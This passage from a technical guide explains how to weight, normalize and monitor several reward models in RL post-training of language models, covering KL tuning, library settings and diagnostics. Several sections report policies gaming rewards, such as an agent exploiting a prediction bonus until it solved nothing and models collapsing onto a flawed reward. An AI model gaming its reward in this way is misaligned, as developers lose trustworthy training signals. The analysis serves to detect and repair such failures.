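Old weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the running example become 1.118 and 0.224. If the developer prefers weights that add up to 1, they can divide both by 1.342 to get 0.83 and 0.17. Dividing $\beta$ by 1.342 as well keeps the optimal policy the same. For temperature scaling, the factor is $T_k$ instead of $\sigma_k$.

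Converting the old weights shows the priorities they implied, which developers may disagree with. In this example, "equal" weights favored helpfulness 5 to 1. The new weights are also easier to maintain, because a developer who replaces a reward model with a version that has 3.4 times the spread can update $\sigma_k$ and leave the weight unchanged.

With nonlinear transforms, the weights can be converted only approximately. For normally distributed scores, the quantile rises by 0.40 per standard deviation at the median, so a weight of about $2.5\,w_k\sigma_k$ matches the old exchange rate there. For a pass-or-fail reward with half credit for ties, a pass has a quantile 0.5 higher than a fail at any pass rate, so the matching weight is $2w_k$. The log-sigmoid needs a weight of $2w_k$ to match near the reference and $w_k$ far below it. Per-group division also has no single matching weight,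 because the required factor $\sigma_k(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt.

### Retune the KL coefficient

With weights of one half each, the combined reward in the example has a standard deviation of 1.05 on raw scores and 0.55 on standardized scores. If $\beta$ stays the same, standardizing makes the KL penalty count about 1.9 times as much relative to differences in reward.

The effect on the trained policy is larger than that. If the combined reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy raises its mean by $s^2/\beta$, and the divergence is

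$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is 55 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for a standard deviation of 1.05 and 15 nats for 0.55. A developer comparing the two policies might conclude that standardizing made training less effective, when it mostly made the penalty stricter. Dividing $\beta$ by 1.9, from 0.1 to 0.052, restores the original divergence but not the original policy, because equal weights on standardized scores favor different responses.

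Whether $\beta$ needs this correction depends on the algorithm. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the correction applies in full. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss after computing the advantages. Those advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling the combined reward doesn't change their balance with the penalty. Normalizing within the group before adding gives advantages with a standard deviation of 0.55 in the example, so the penalty counts 1.8 times as much as under GRPO. GDPO removes this difference by dividing by the batch's standard deviation at the end. Wang and colleagues keep that step in SA-MRPO because their weights change during training, and without it the size of the updates would change too.

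The reward is a poor guide for choosing $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. In experiments with PPO, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that a looser penalty led to higher rewards and more drift from the original policy. Choosing the run with the highest reward would therefore tend to select the weakest penalty.

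It is better to decide how far the policy may move, which Lambert calls a "KL budget", and choose $\beta$ to match. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. This practice goes back to Ziegler and colleagues. Adjusting $\beta$ this way also corrects for a change in the size of the combined reward, but it cannot correct the balance between reward models, because the penalty applies to their sum.

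*GuirlVG* (2025), on training models to locate elements on a screen, instead multiplies $\beta$ by the reward divided by its maximum. This scored 1.8 points higher than the best fixed $\beta$ tested. Like SA-MRPO, the method needs a known maximum, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

### Does equal variance mean equal importance?

Standardized scores with equal weights look neutral, and a serious argument from moral philosophy supports this. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces much the same problem, because each theory scores the options in its own unit and the person wants to add the scores, weighted by how credible each theory seems. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues that equally credible theories should have an "equal say", and that giving them equal variance is the best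 statistical way to achieve this.

Their first argument is geometric. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest constant set of scores. For helpfulness scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the nearest constant set is 3, 3, 3 and 3, at a distance of $\sqrt{9+1+1+9} = 4.47$. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, provided it is Euclidean. Measuring distance by the largest single difference would instead lead to min–max scaling, which gives every theory the same range.

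The second argument concerns what a little extra weight achieves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only equal variances ensure that a tiny increase in credence benefits every theory equally by its own standards. KL-penalized training has a similar property. For the optimal policy,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[z_k]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(z_k)}{\beta}.$$

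When all the weights are close to zero, $\pi^*$ is close to the reference policy, and each standardized score has a variance of 1. The same small increase in weight then raises any reward by the same number of its own standard deviations.

The philosophers also prefer to normalize over all decisions together rather than within each one. Telling a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and normalizing each decision separately would erase that difference. Normalizing separately can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally weighted reward models rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. In groups of two, standardizing reduces each model's scores to a vote for the response it ranks higher, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Both points strengthen the earlier case for a batch-wide standard deviation.

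In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that variance normalization can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. Per-group division has a comparable fault. One point of harmlessness was worth 5 points of helpfulness on the first example prompt and 112 on the second. At those rates, training would favor giving up 0.6 points of harmlessness to gain 4 of helpfulness on the first prompt, and giving up 4.4 points of helpfulness to gain 0.04 of harmlessness on the second. Together, these trades lower helpfulness by 0.4 and harmlessness by 0.56, so no fixed exchange rate would favor both.

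The main objection to equal variance is that more may be at stake under some theories than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this, and disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how they really compare. The objection seems stronger for reward models, because we have no obligation to treat them fairly. A harmlessness score may vary little because the responses are about equally safe, as on the second example prompt.

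The mix of calibration prompts can also change a reward's weight by accident. Suppose the harmlessness reward has a standard deviation of 2 within dangerous prompts and 0.1 within ordinary ones. The pooled standard deviation is 0.46 if 5% of the prompts are dangerous and 1.42 if half are. A developer who raises the share of dangerous prompts from 5% to half because they care more about safety would therefore cut the marginal weight of harmlessness to about a third. Equal variance is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but it shouldn't override a stated priority.

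### Reliability matters too

A score can also vary a lot because it is noisy. Suppose two qualities matter equally and each has a standard deviation of 1. One reward model adds noise with a variance of 0.25, and the other adds noise with a variance of 4. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance of the first score and 20% of the second. If everything is normally distributed and independent, the best estimate of each quality is the centered raw score times the corresponding fraction, 0.8 or 0.2. On standardized scores this gives weights of 0.89 and 0.45, so the more reliable model should count twice as much. In general, the weight on a standardized score should be the importance of the quality times the correlation between the score and the quality.

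Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, present evidence that reliability differs enough to matter. A language model rated pairs of responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy of the ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over many values, and the rule's accuracy at picking the response people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. They therefore set the weights by

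$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy and $\tau$ is 2. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, these weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, these weights reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. The experiments measured how well the combined score ranks responses and included no reinforcement learning.

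Entropy is only a stand-in for reliability. Ratings that are half 0s and half 1s have the largest possible variance but an entropy of just 0.69, so the finding is weak evidence about high variance itself. A theorem in *ENCORE* shows that a maximally entropic rule gets almost no weight when the weights are fitted to preferences, but it assumes that such a rule cannot tell good responses from bad, and a rule could spread its ratings evenly and still rank every pair correctly. At the other extreme, a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. The earlier version of the work, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), considers this unlikely with a capable judge. It also found that the correlation was usually weaker when it treated the ratings as continuous, which is how a learned reward model's scores behave. A developer who has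 human comparisons for each quality can measure accuracy directly instead of using entropy.

### When lowering a weight changes little

A weight's effect may not be proportionate to its size, even when the units are well chosen. In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on the length reward, applying GDPO's weights after normalizing. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

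They attribute this to a difference in difficulty. As an illustration, suppose a careful long answer is correct with probability $p$ and a short guess is correct with probability $q$. With a weight $w$ on brevity, the long answer earns an average reward of $p$ and the guess earns $q + w$. Guessing has the higher average reward whenever $w > p - q$. On a hard problem with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, any weight above 0.15 is too high, so guessing still scores higher after the weight is cut from 1 to 0.5.

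They fix this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The guess then scores $q(1+w)$, which is 0.1 at a weight of 1, and the careful answer scores higher. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with averages calculated from the published scores on five benchmarks.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
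| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The condition raised accuracy on AIME with both methods, though GRPO's average over the five benchmarks didn't change. It also made the weight effective, and lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

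In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found more severe failures with rewards that were easier to exploit. In one setting, they rewarded correct answers and, as a deliberate flaw, any negative final answer. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the flawed reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4% it reached with the correctness reward alone. With the same weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 4.0% and gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Smaller weights on the flawed reward only delayed the collapse. One reason is that when every answer to a prompt is wrong, only the flawed reward varies, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that reward's weight.

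When they rewarded answers under 200 tokens instead, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights failed at both model sizes. When they gave the brevity reward only to correct answers, the larger model solved 58.1% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness-only training. They prove a guarantee for this rule in a simplified setting with two pass-or-fail rewards, one of which clearly has priority.

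Applying the same condition to learned reward models requires a threshold such as "harmless enough," which needs scores with a meaningful zero. Raw Bradley-Terry scores lack one. Liu and colleagues set the conditional reward to 0 when a response fails the condition. Zero is the minimum for a pass-or-fail reward but the average for a standardized one, so a harmful response would get more credit for helpfulness than a harmless response that is slightly less helpful than average. Giving failing responses the lowest helpfulness score in the group avoids this.

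Sometimes a developer wants a reward to reach a certain level but has no particular trade-off between rewards in mind. *What to Edit Next* (2026), a paper on suggesting follow-up edits to images, sets targets for length and diversity. After each batch, it raises the weight for any target the batch missed and lowers the weight for any target the batch met.

### Equal weights that nobody tuned

Once the scores are on a common scale, deciding where each reward applies can matter more than tuning its weight. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) standardized three rewards with each batch's mean and standard deviation and gave each a weight of 1. The rewards were a Bradley-Terry model of human preference, a check that the image contained what the prompt requested, and a penalty for unrequested additions. The same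 weights were used with two preference models and two image generators.

The third reward applied only to prompts that a language model had classified as strict, since additions are welcome when a prompt leaves room for them. A later run used detectors for two tricks the generator had learned, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. When a detector found one, it removed any positive preference score but left a negative one unchanged, so avoiding the tricks earned no extra reward. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained FLUX.2 generator to the original.

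| Rewards | With their own preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested content (an earlier recipe) | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| All three, on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| All three, with additions penalized on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus detectors as a fourth reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, plus detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

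With PickScore, penalizing additions on every prompt did worse than the earlier recipe, which had no such penalty. Using the detectors as a veto did far better than using them as a fourth reward, but slightly worse than using no detectors. Averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best result, 66.0% with their own preference model. In blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, the averaged model rated 69 points above the original generator.

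The study shows that untuned weights can work well when each reward applies only where it is relevant. It doesn't show that equal weights are the best choice, because it reports no runs with other weights. It also used only one random seed and picked the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts used for the reported results.

### A procedure for choosing the weights

1. **Normalize, then freeze the statistics.** Otherwise the exchange rate may move while the developer is trying to set it.
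2. **Start from stated priorities.** Show people pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. If they are evenly split when one is a full standard deviation more helpful and the other half a standard deviation more harmless, harmlessness should have twice the weight. With a few hundred such judgments, a logistic regression on the score differences can estimate the weights, and it will tend to give noisy reward models less weight. If there are no judgments to use, start from equal weights.
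3. **Fix the KL budget.** Changing the ratio of the weights also changes the spread of the total. In the running example, standardized scores have a combined standard deviation of 0.55 with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.74 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. At a fixed $\beta$, the second run would also move further from the reference policy. Rescale each pair of weights to give the total a standard deviation of 1, or hold the divergence at a target.
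4. **Sweep the ratio on a log scale.** Ratios of 1:4, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1 are a good first set. Even steps in the weight itself are uneven in the ratio, since going from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies it by 1.5 and going from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 2.25. Liu and colleagues saw no clear effect until they had cut the weight by a factor of four, so a sweep within a factor of two could easily miss it. If the whole sweep changes little, try a condition on the easier reward before trying more extreme weights.
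5. **Judge each run by held-out evaluations of each quality.** Use human raters or judges that played no part in training. The combined reward cannot rank the runs, because each run defines it with different weights, and it can rise while quality falls. In Li, Woo and colleagues' failed runs, it kept rising as correctness collapsed. Discard any run that another run beats on every quality, and choose among the rest by the priorities from step 2.

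## Check the balance during training and repair it

Well-chosen weights work as intended only if the training code applies them in the right units, and the balance can still change as the policy learns. A developer can check the code in a few minutes before training starts, and can detect later changes in the balance by taking a few extra measurements at every step.

### The scale test

A scale-free pipeline produces the same advantages after one reward model's scores are multiplied by ten and then increased by five. To test this, we can compute the advantages for a batch of stored scores before and after the change. The table applies this test to the harmlessness scores in the running example, with both weights at 1.

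| Response | Harmlessness | Advantage, GRPO on the raw sum | Advantage, normalized in the group, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 → −1 | 1.14 → −0.73 | 0 → 0 |
| B | 0.2 → 7 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| C | 0.6 → 11 | −0.19 → 1.21 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| D | −0.2 → 3 | −1.53 → −1.21 | −1.79 → −1.79 |

GRPO on the raw sum fails the test, and response A's advantage drops from the largest to a negative value. Code that uses stored means, deviations, reference scores or temperatures must first recompute them from the altered scores, or a correct pipeline will fail too. Differences below about 1% usually come from the small constant in the denominator.

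Adding five to the scores on only half of the prompts shows whether the code pools its standard deviation over prompts. The shift widens a pooled deviation and so changes the balance, but it has no effect if the code centers each reward by prompt first. Adding five to every score doesn't reveal this difference.

A pipeline that deliberately uses meaningful units, such as calibrated ratings, should fail the scale test.

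The next check is to restore the scores and double the weight on helpfulness. With per-group normalization, the advantages in the last column should become 1.34, 1.34, 0.45 and −3.13, apart from any rescaling common to the whole batch. If they don't change at all, the code probably applies the weight before it normalizes, and the division cancels it.

### What the library settings do

By default, TRL, Hugging Face's training library, doesn't put reward scores on a common scale before adding them. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, it adds the weighted raw scores and then normalizes the total, unless the developer selects `normalize_then_sum`. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a similar choice in that library. Rhetee and yue-zeng-yue (2026), in *[algo] feat*, added GDPO to verl, another open-source library, with settings for the reward names and weights.

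| Setting | Divides each reward by its own deviation? | Source of the deviation | Second normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, `sum_then_normalize` (default) | No, only the total | The group by default, or the whole batch | None |
| TRL, `normalize_then_sum` | Yes | The group | Whole batch |
| NeMo RL, `gdpo` | Only if `normalize_rewards` is on | The group | Whole batch, always |
| verl, GDPO | Yes | The group | Whole batch |

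An algorithm's name doesn't reliably tell you what the code does. With `normalize_rewards` off, NeMo RL's `gdpo` setting still runs the final batch normalization, but it sums the rewards at their raw scales. For AReaL, another library, inclusionAI's *grpo series* lists "GRPO" as using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. With Bradley-Terry scores, subtracting a batch mean leaves each prompt's arbitrary offset in the advantage.

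Listing the weights in the wrong order can also assign them to the wrong rewards. NeMo RL matches its list of weights to the reward names in alphabetical order. Harmlessness comes before helpfulness, so a developer who enters 2 and 1 to favor helpfulness gives harmlessness the weight of 2.

A second normalization of the total, such as GDPO's batch step, is usually harmless. In verl, however, the final step averages over the tokens of all responses, so longer responses count more. If the batch contained only the four example responses and D were four times as long as each of the others, the average would be negative and A's advantage would rise from 0 to 0.63. This shifts the cutoff between responses that gain probability and those that lose it, but doesn't change the balance between the reward models.

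Normalizing each reward twice can do more damage. If a developer divides each score by a fixed deviation and then selects `normalize_then_sum`, the division within each group cancels the fixed deviation, and the exchange rate again varies from prompt to prompt.

No setting in the table both centers each reward by prompt and divides it by its own batch-wide standard deviation. A developer can get the same balance by using TRL's default and setting each weight to $w_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the reward's within-prompt standard deviation, measured on the calibration set.

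By default, TRL sets the KL coefficient to 0 and logs the KL divergence only if the coefficient isn't 0, so a developer with a KL budget has to set a nonzero coefficient. TRL also leaves a reward out of the sum when its function returns no value, which has the same effect as a score of zero. That is fine if the reward is missing for every response to a prompt. But if a reward model that usually scores around −9 returns no value for a single response, that response gains about 9 points over the rest of its group.

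### What to log

Training logs should include the mean and within-prompt deviation of each reward model's raw scores. The current deviation divided by the stored one shows how outdated the frozen statistics are. In the earlier example of a policy that became reliably helpful, this ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.5 for helpfulness.

It also helps to count the groups in which a reward is constant. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, so a practical rule is to treat a reward as constant in any group where its deviation is less than a tenth of its deviation across the batch. The example prompt on which harmlessness varied by plus or minus 0.02 would count, because the batch-wide deviation was 0.32.

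The most direct check on the balance is the correlation between each reward model's scores and the final advantage, computed within each group and averaged over groups. It reflects every weight, clip and normalization in the code, so it can expose a mistake such as weights in the wrong order. For two rewards that the code normalizes within each group and weights equally, the two correlations should be the same, as in the running example (0.55). With 64 groups of eight responses, the standard error of each averaged correlation is at most about 0.05. Groups in which the reward is constant have no correlation, so the average should exclude them, and their count should be checked instead.

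All of these numbers come from the reward models, so they can't be used on their own to tell whether the policy has learned to exploit one of those models. Detecting this exploitation requires regular held-out evaluations of each quality, like those used to choose the weights. If a reward's raw mean rises while the evaluation score for that quality falls, correcting the balance alone won't solve the problem.

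Most libraries cover only part of this list. TRL logs each reward's mean and standard deviation, and the fraction of samples whose reward has zero deviation, but you can't tell from that single fraction which reward model is constant. NeMo RL logs only the total reward by default, although the separate rewards are available in the batch. NVIDIA recommends a control run that changes only the advantage estimator, which is the clearest way to tell whether normalization caused a change in the results.

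### Four runs that normalized each reward separately

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a case where normalizing rewards separately didn't help. The project trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Its best version added five rewards, for answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and the agent's actions. A gate made the credit for good search behavior depend on a correct answer. Verma then tried four versions that normalized the rewards separately.

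| Version | Rewards | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five rewards | Failed, best score not measured |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or unstable, best score not measured |
| G3 | Strategy rewards with a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213 |
| G4 | A budget based on marginal utility | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma calls this method GDPO (Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization) and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO. Both methods standardize each reward within the group before combining the rewards.

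Verma argues that the rewards were correlated, so normalizing them separately produced updates that partly canceled, and that the gate had already solved the problem separate normalization addresses. However, the updates cancel only if the rewards are opposed. Accuracy and a penalty on search cost may well be opposed, because the attempts that searched well also cost more.

Dilution is a simpler explanation, and Verma mentions it for G1 and G4 in the table of runs. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal spread and equal weight, accuracy accounts for only 20% of the variance in their sum. A run with a much larger weight on accuracy would test this.

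The run logs are weak evidence against separate normalization in general. Running out of memory doesn't show that a reward is poorly balanced, and two of the four versions have no measured best score. The table lists Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the policy from losing its randomness too quickly, only for the successful version, so the versions may differ in more than their rewards. Because all four versions differ from one another, each is a single attempt. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends at least three random seeds.

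The logs are more useful as a guide to monitoring. In the failing runs, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. When the number reaches 1.5 times its usual level, Verma treats it as a warning, saves a checkpoint and lowers the learning rate. The threshold comes from these few runs, so other projects would need their own, but logging a simple measure of behavior takes almost no effort.

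When the reward with the highest variance dominates, Verma recommends a correctness gate instead of dividing by the variance. A gate works well when a program can check the answer. It doesn't put two learned reward models on a common scale, so it can't replace normalization for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How a small bonus took over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026) provides much stronger evidence about a different failure. Its agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Success earned a reward of 10. At every step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, so the bonus looks harmless next to the 10 for success. Training collapsed as follows:

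1. All four attempts at a task often failed, so none of them earned the 10. The remaining differences came from the prediction bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions.
2. GRPO divided these differences by their own standard deviation. The code pooled all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 numbers. Suppose accuracy rises by 1 on four of those steps, falls by 1 on four others, and stays the same on the rest. The bonuses are then ±0.1 or 0, their standard deviation is 0.02, and the advantages reach ±5. With a coefficient of 0.01, the bonuses and their deviation are both ten times smaller, and the advantages still reach ±5.
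3. These large advantages favored actions with predictable results, so the agent kept returning to familiar places.
4. It then solved fewer tasks, which produced more groups of four failures and gave the bonus even more influence.
5. In the end, the agent predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and solved nothing.

The experiments used coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached between 7 and 9 in each case, with no trend across the coefficients, and the success rate ended at 1% or less. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed. The table compares several remedies on the 4-billion-parameter model.

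| Training | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| No bonus, usual GRPO | 49.5% |
| Bonus, usual GRPO | 1.0% |
| Bonus, normalized separately, with its contribution capped | 31.2% |
| Bonus, groups of four failures removed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, group mean subtracted but no division | 51.6% |
| No bonus, group mean subtracted but no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse. In verl, this means changing one setting, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, which is also documented in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. But the bonus still brought no benefit, so deleting it would have worked as well. Separate normalization avoided the collapse but left the agent well below the baseline. Most of these results come from a single seed with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the differences between the first row and the bottom two are too small to matter.

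A random bonus with the same variance lowered success to 23.4%, so amplified noise did serious damage by itself. The complete collapses occurred only with a bonus that the agent could learn to exploit. Training with the prediction bonus also failed on WebShop, a shopping simulation that gives partial scores, so the main reward doesn't have to be exactly constant for training to fail. The result is therefore relevant to learned reward models, whose scores are rarely constant, although the study didn't test any.

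Early repair matters because none of the fixes tested in the study restored a collapsed agent. When the division was turned off 70 steps after the collapse, the agent still had no successes in 11 more evaluations. Phasing out the bonus early in training kept success at 40.1%, but a slower phase-out failed. A developer who sees this collapse should go back to an earlier checkpoint before changing the normalization.

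The runs logged only the average bonus, not its spread within groups, so the study couldn't measure the bonus's share of the variance directly. It did find an alarm that went off 13 to 73 steps before three collapses that weren't used to design it. The alarm triggered only when the policy's randomness had dropped, predictions were nearly perfect and attempts were close to the maximum length. Those signals are specific to this task, but the share of groups in which the main reward is constant is easier to use elsewhere. That share rose to 100% in a run that recorded it.

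NeMo RL can clip advantages, for instance at ±5, to limit the effect of small standard deviations. Clipping doesn't remove amplified noise that falls within the limits. On the example prompt with nearly constant harmlessness scores, the amplified scores are only ±1, so clipping leaves them unchanged.

### When a new weight changes nothing

If a new weight seems to have no effect, you can recompute the advantages from the same stored scores with the old and new weights. If the advantages are identical, the weight cancels somewhere in the code or the algebra. If they change but the policy's behavior doesn't, one reward may be much easier to earn than the other. A condition like the one Liu and colleagues put on their length reward may help in that case.

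Changing a reward's weight can also have no effect when the reward depends on the other responses in the group. For example, if a group has two responses and the diversity bonus is the distance between them, both get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that GRPO gives such a bonus only a third of its proper weight in groups of four, and three sevenths in groups of eight. Multiplying the weight by 3 or 7/3, respectively, corrects this, but no multiplier works for groups of two, or in general for a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model and groups of two, the policy settled on the single best answer whether the bonus had a weight of 0, 1 or 5. With groups of four and three times the weight, it reached the intended mix of answers.

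### Symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward has almost no correlation with the advantage | Its within-prompt spread is small, or the weights are in the wrong order | Compare $w_k s_k$ across rewards, then double its weight and recompute the advantages | Divide each reward by a fixed within-prompt deviation, or correct the order |
| One reward dominates the advantage | Its unit is larger, or several reward models measure the same quality | Run the scale test and check the correlations between centered scores | Rescale the reward, or merge the duplicates |
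| A reward is nearly constant in many groups but still strongly affects their advantages | Division by a tiny deviation amplifies noise after the reward saturates | Recompute the advantages with a batch-wide deviation, and have people judge pairs with small score gaps | Use a batch-wide deviation or a minimum denominator, and remove any bonus that adds nothing |
| The balance drifts although no setting has changed | The stored statistics no longer match the policy | Track the ratio of the current deviation to the stored one | Keep the exchange rate if people still agree with it; otherwise choose new weights |
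| New weights leave the advantages unchanged | The code normalizes after weighting, the other rewards are constant, or the group mean cancels the bonus | Recompute the advantages from stored scores, with and without the constant groups | Apply weights after normalizing, stop dividing by the group's deviation, or use larger groups with a corrected weight |
| New weights change the advantages but not the behavior | One reward is much easier to earn | Compare how quickly each reward rises when trained alone | Pay the easier reward only when the response meets the harder goal |
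| The balance depends on which prompts are in the batch | Prompt offsets enter a pooled deviation | Add five to one reward's scores on half of the prompts | Center each reward by prompt before estimating its spread |
| A reward rises while its outside evaluation falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Read the highest-scoring responses | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then cap the reward, strengthen the KL penalty or retrain the reward model |
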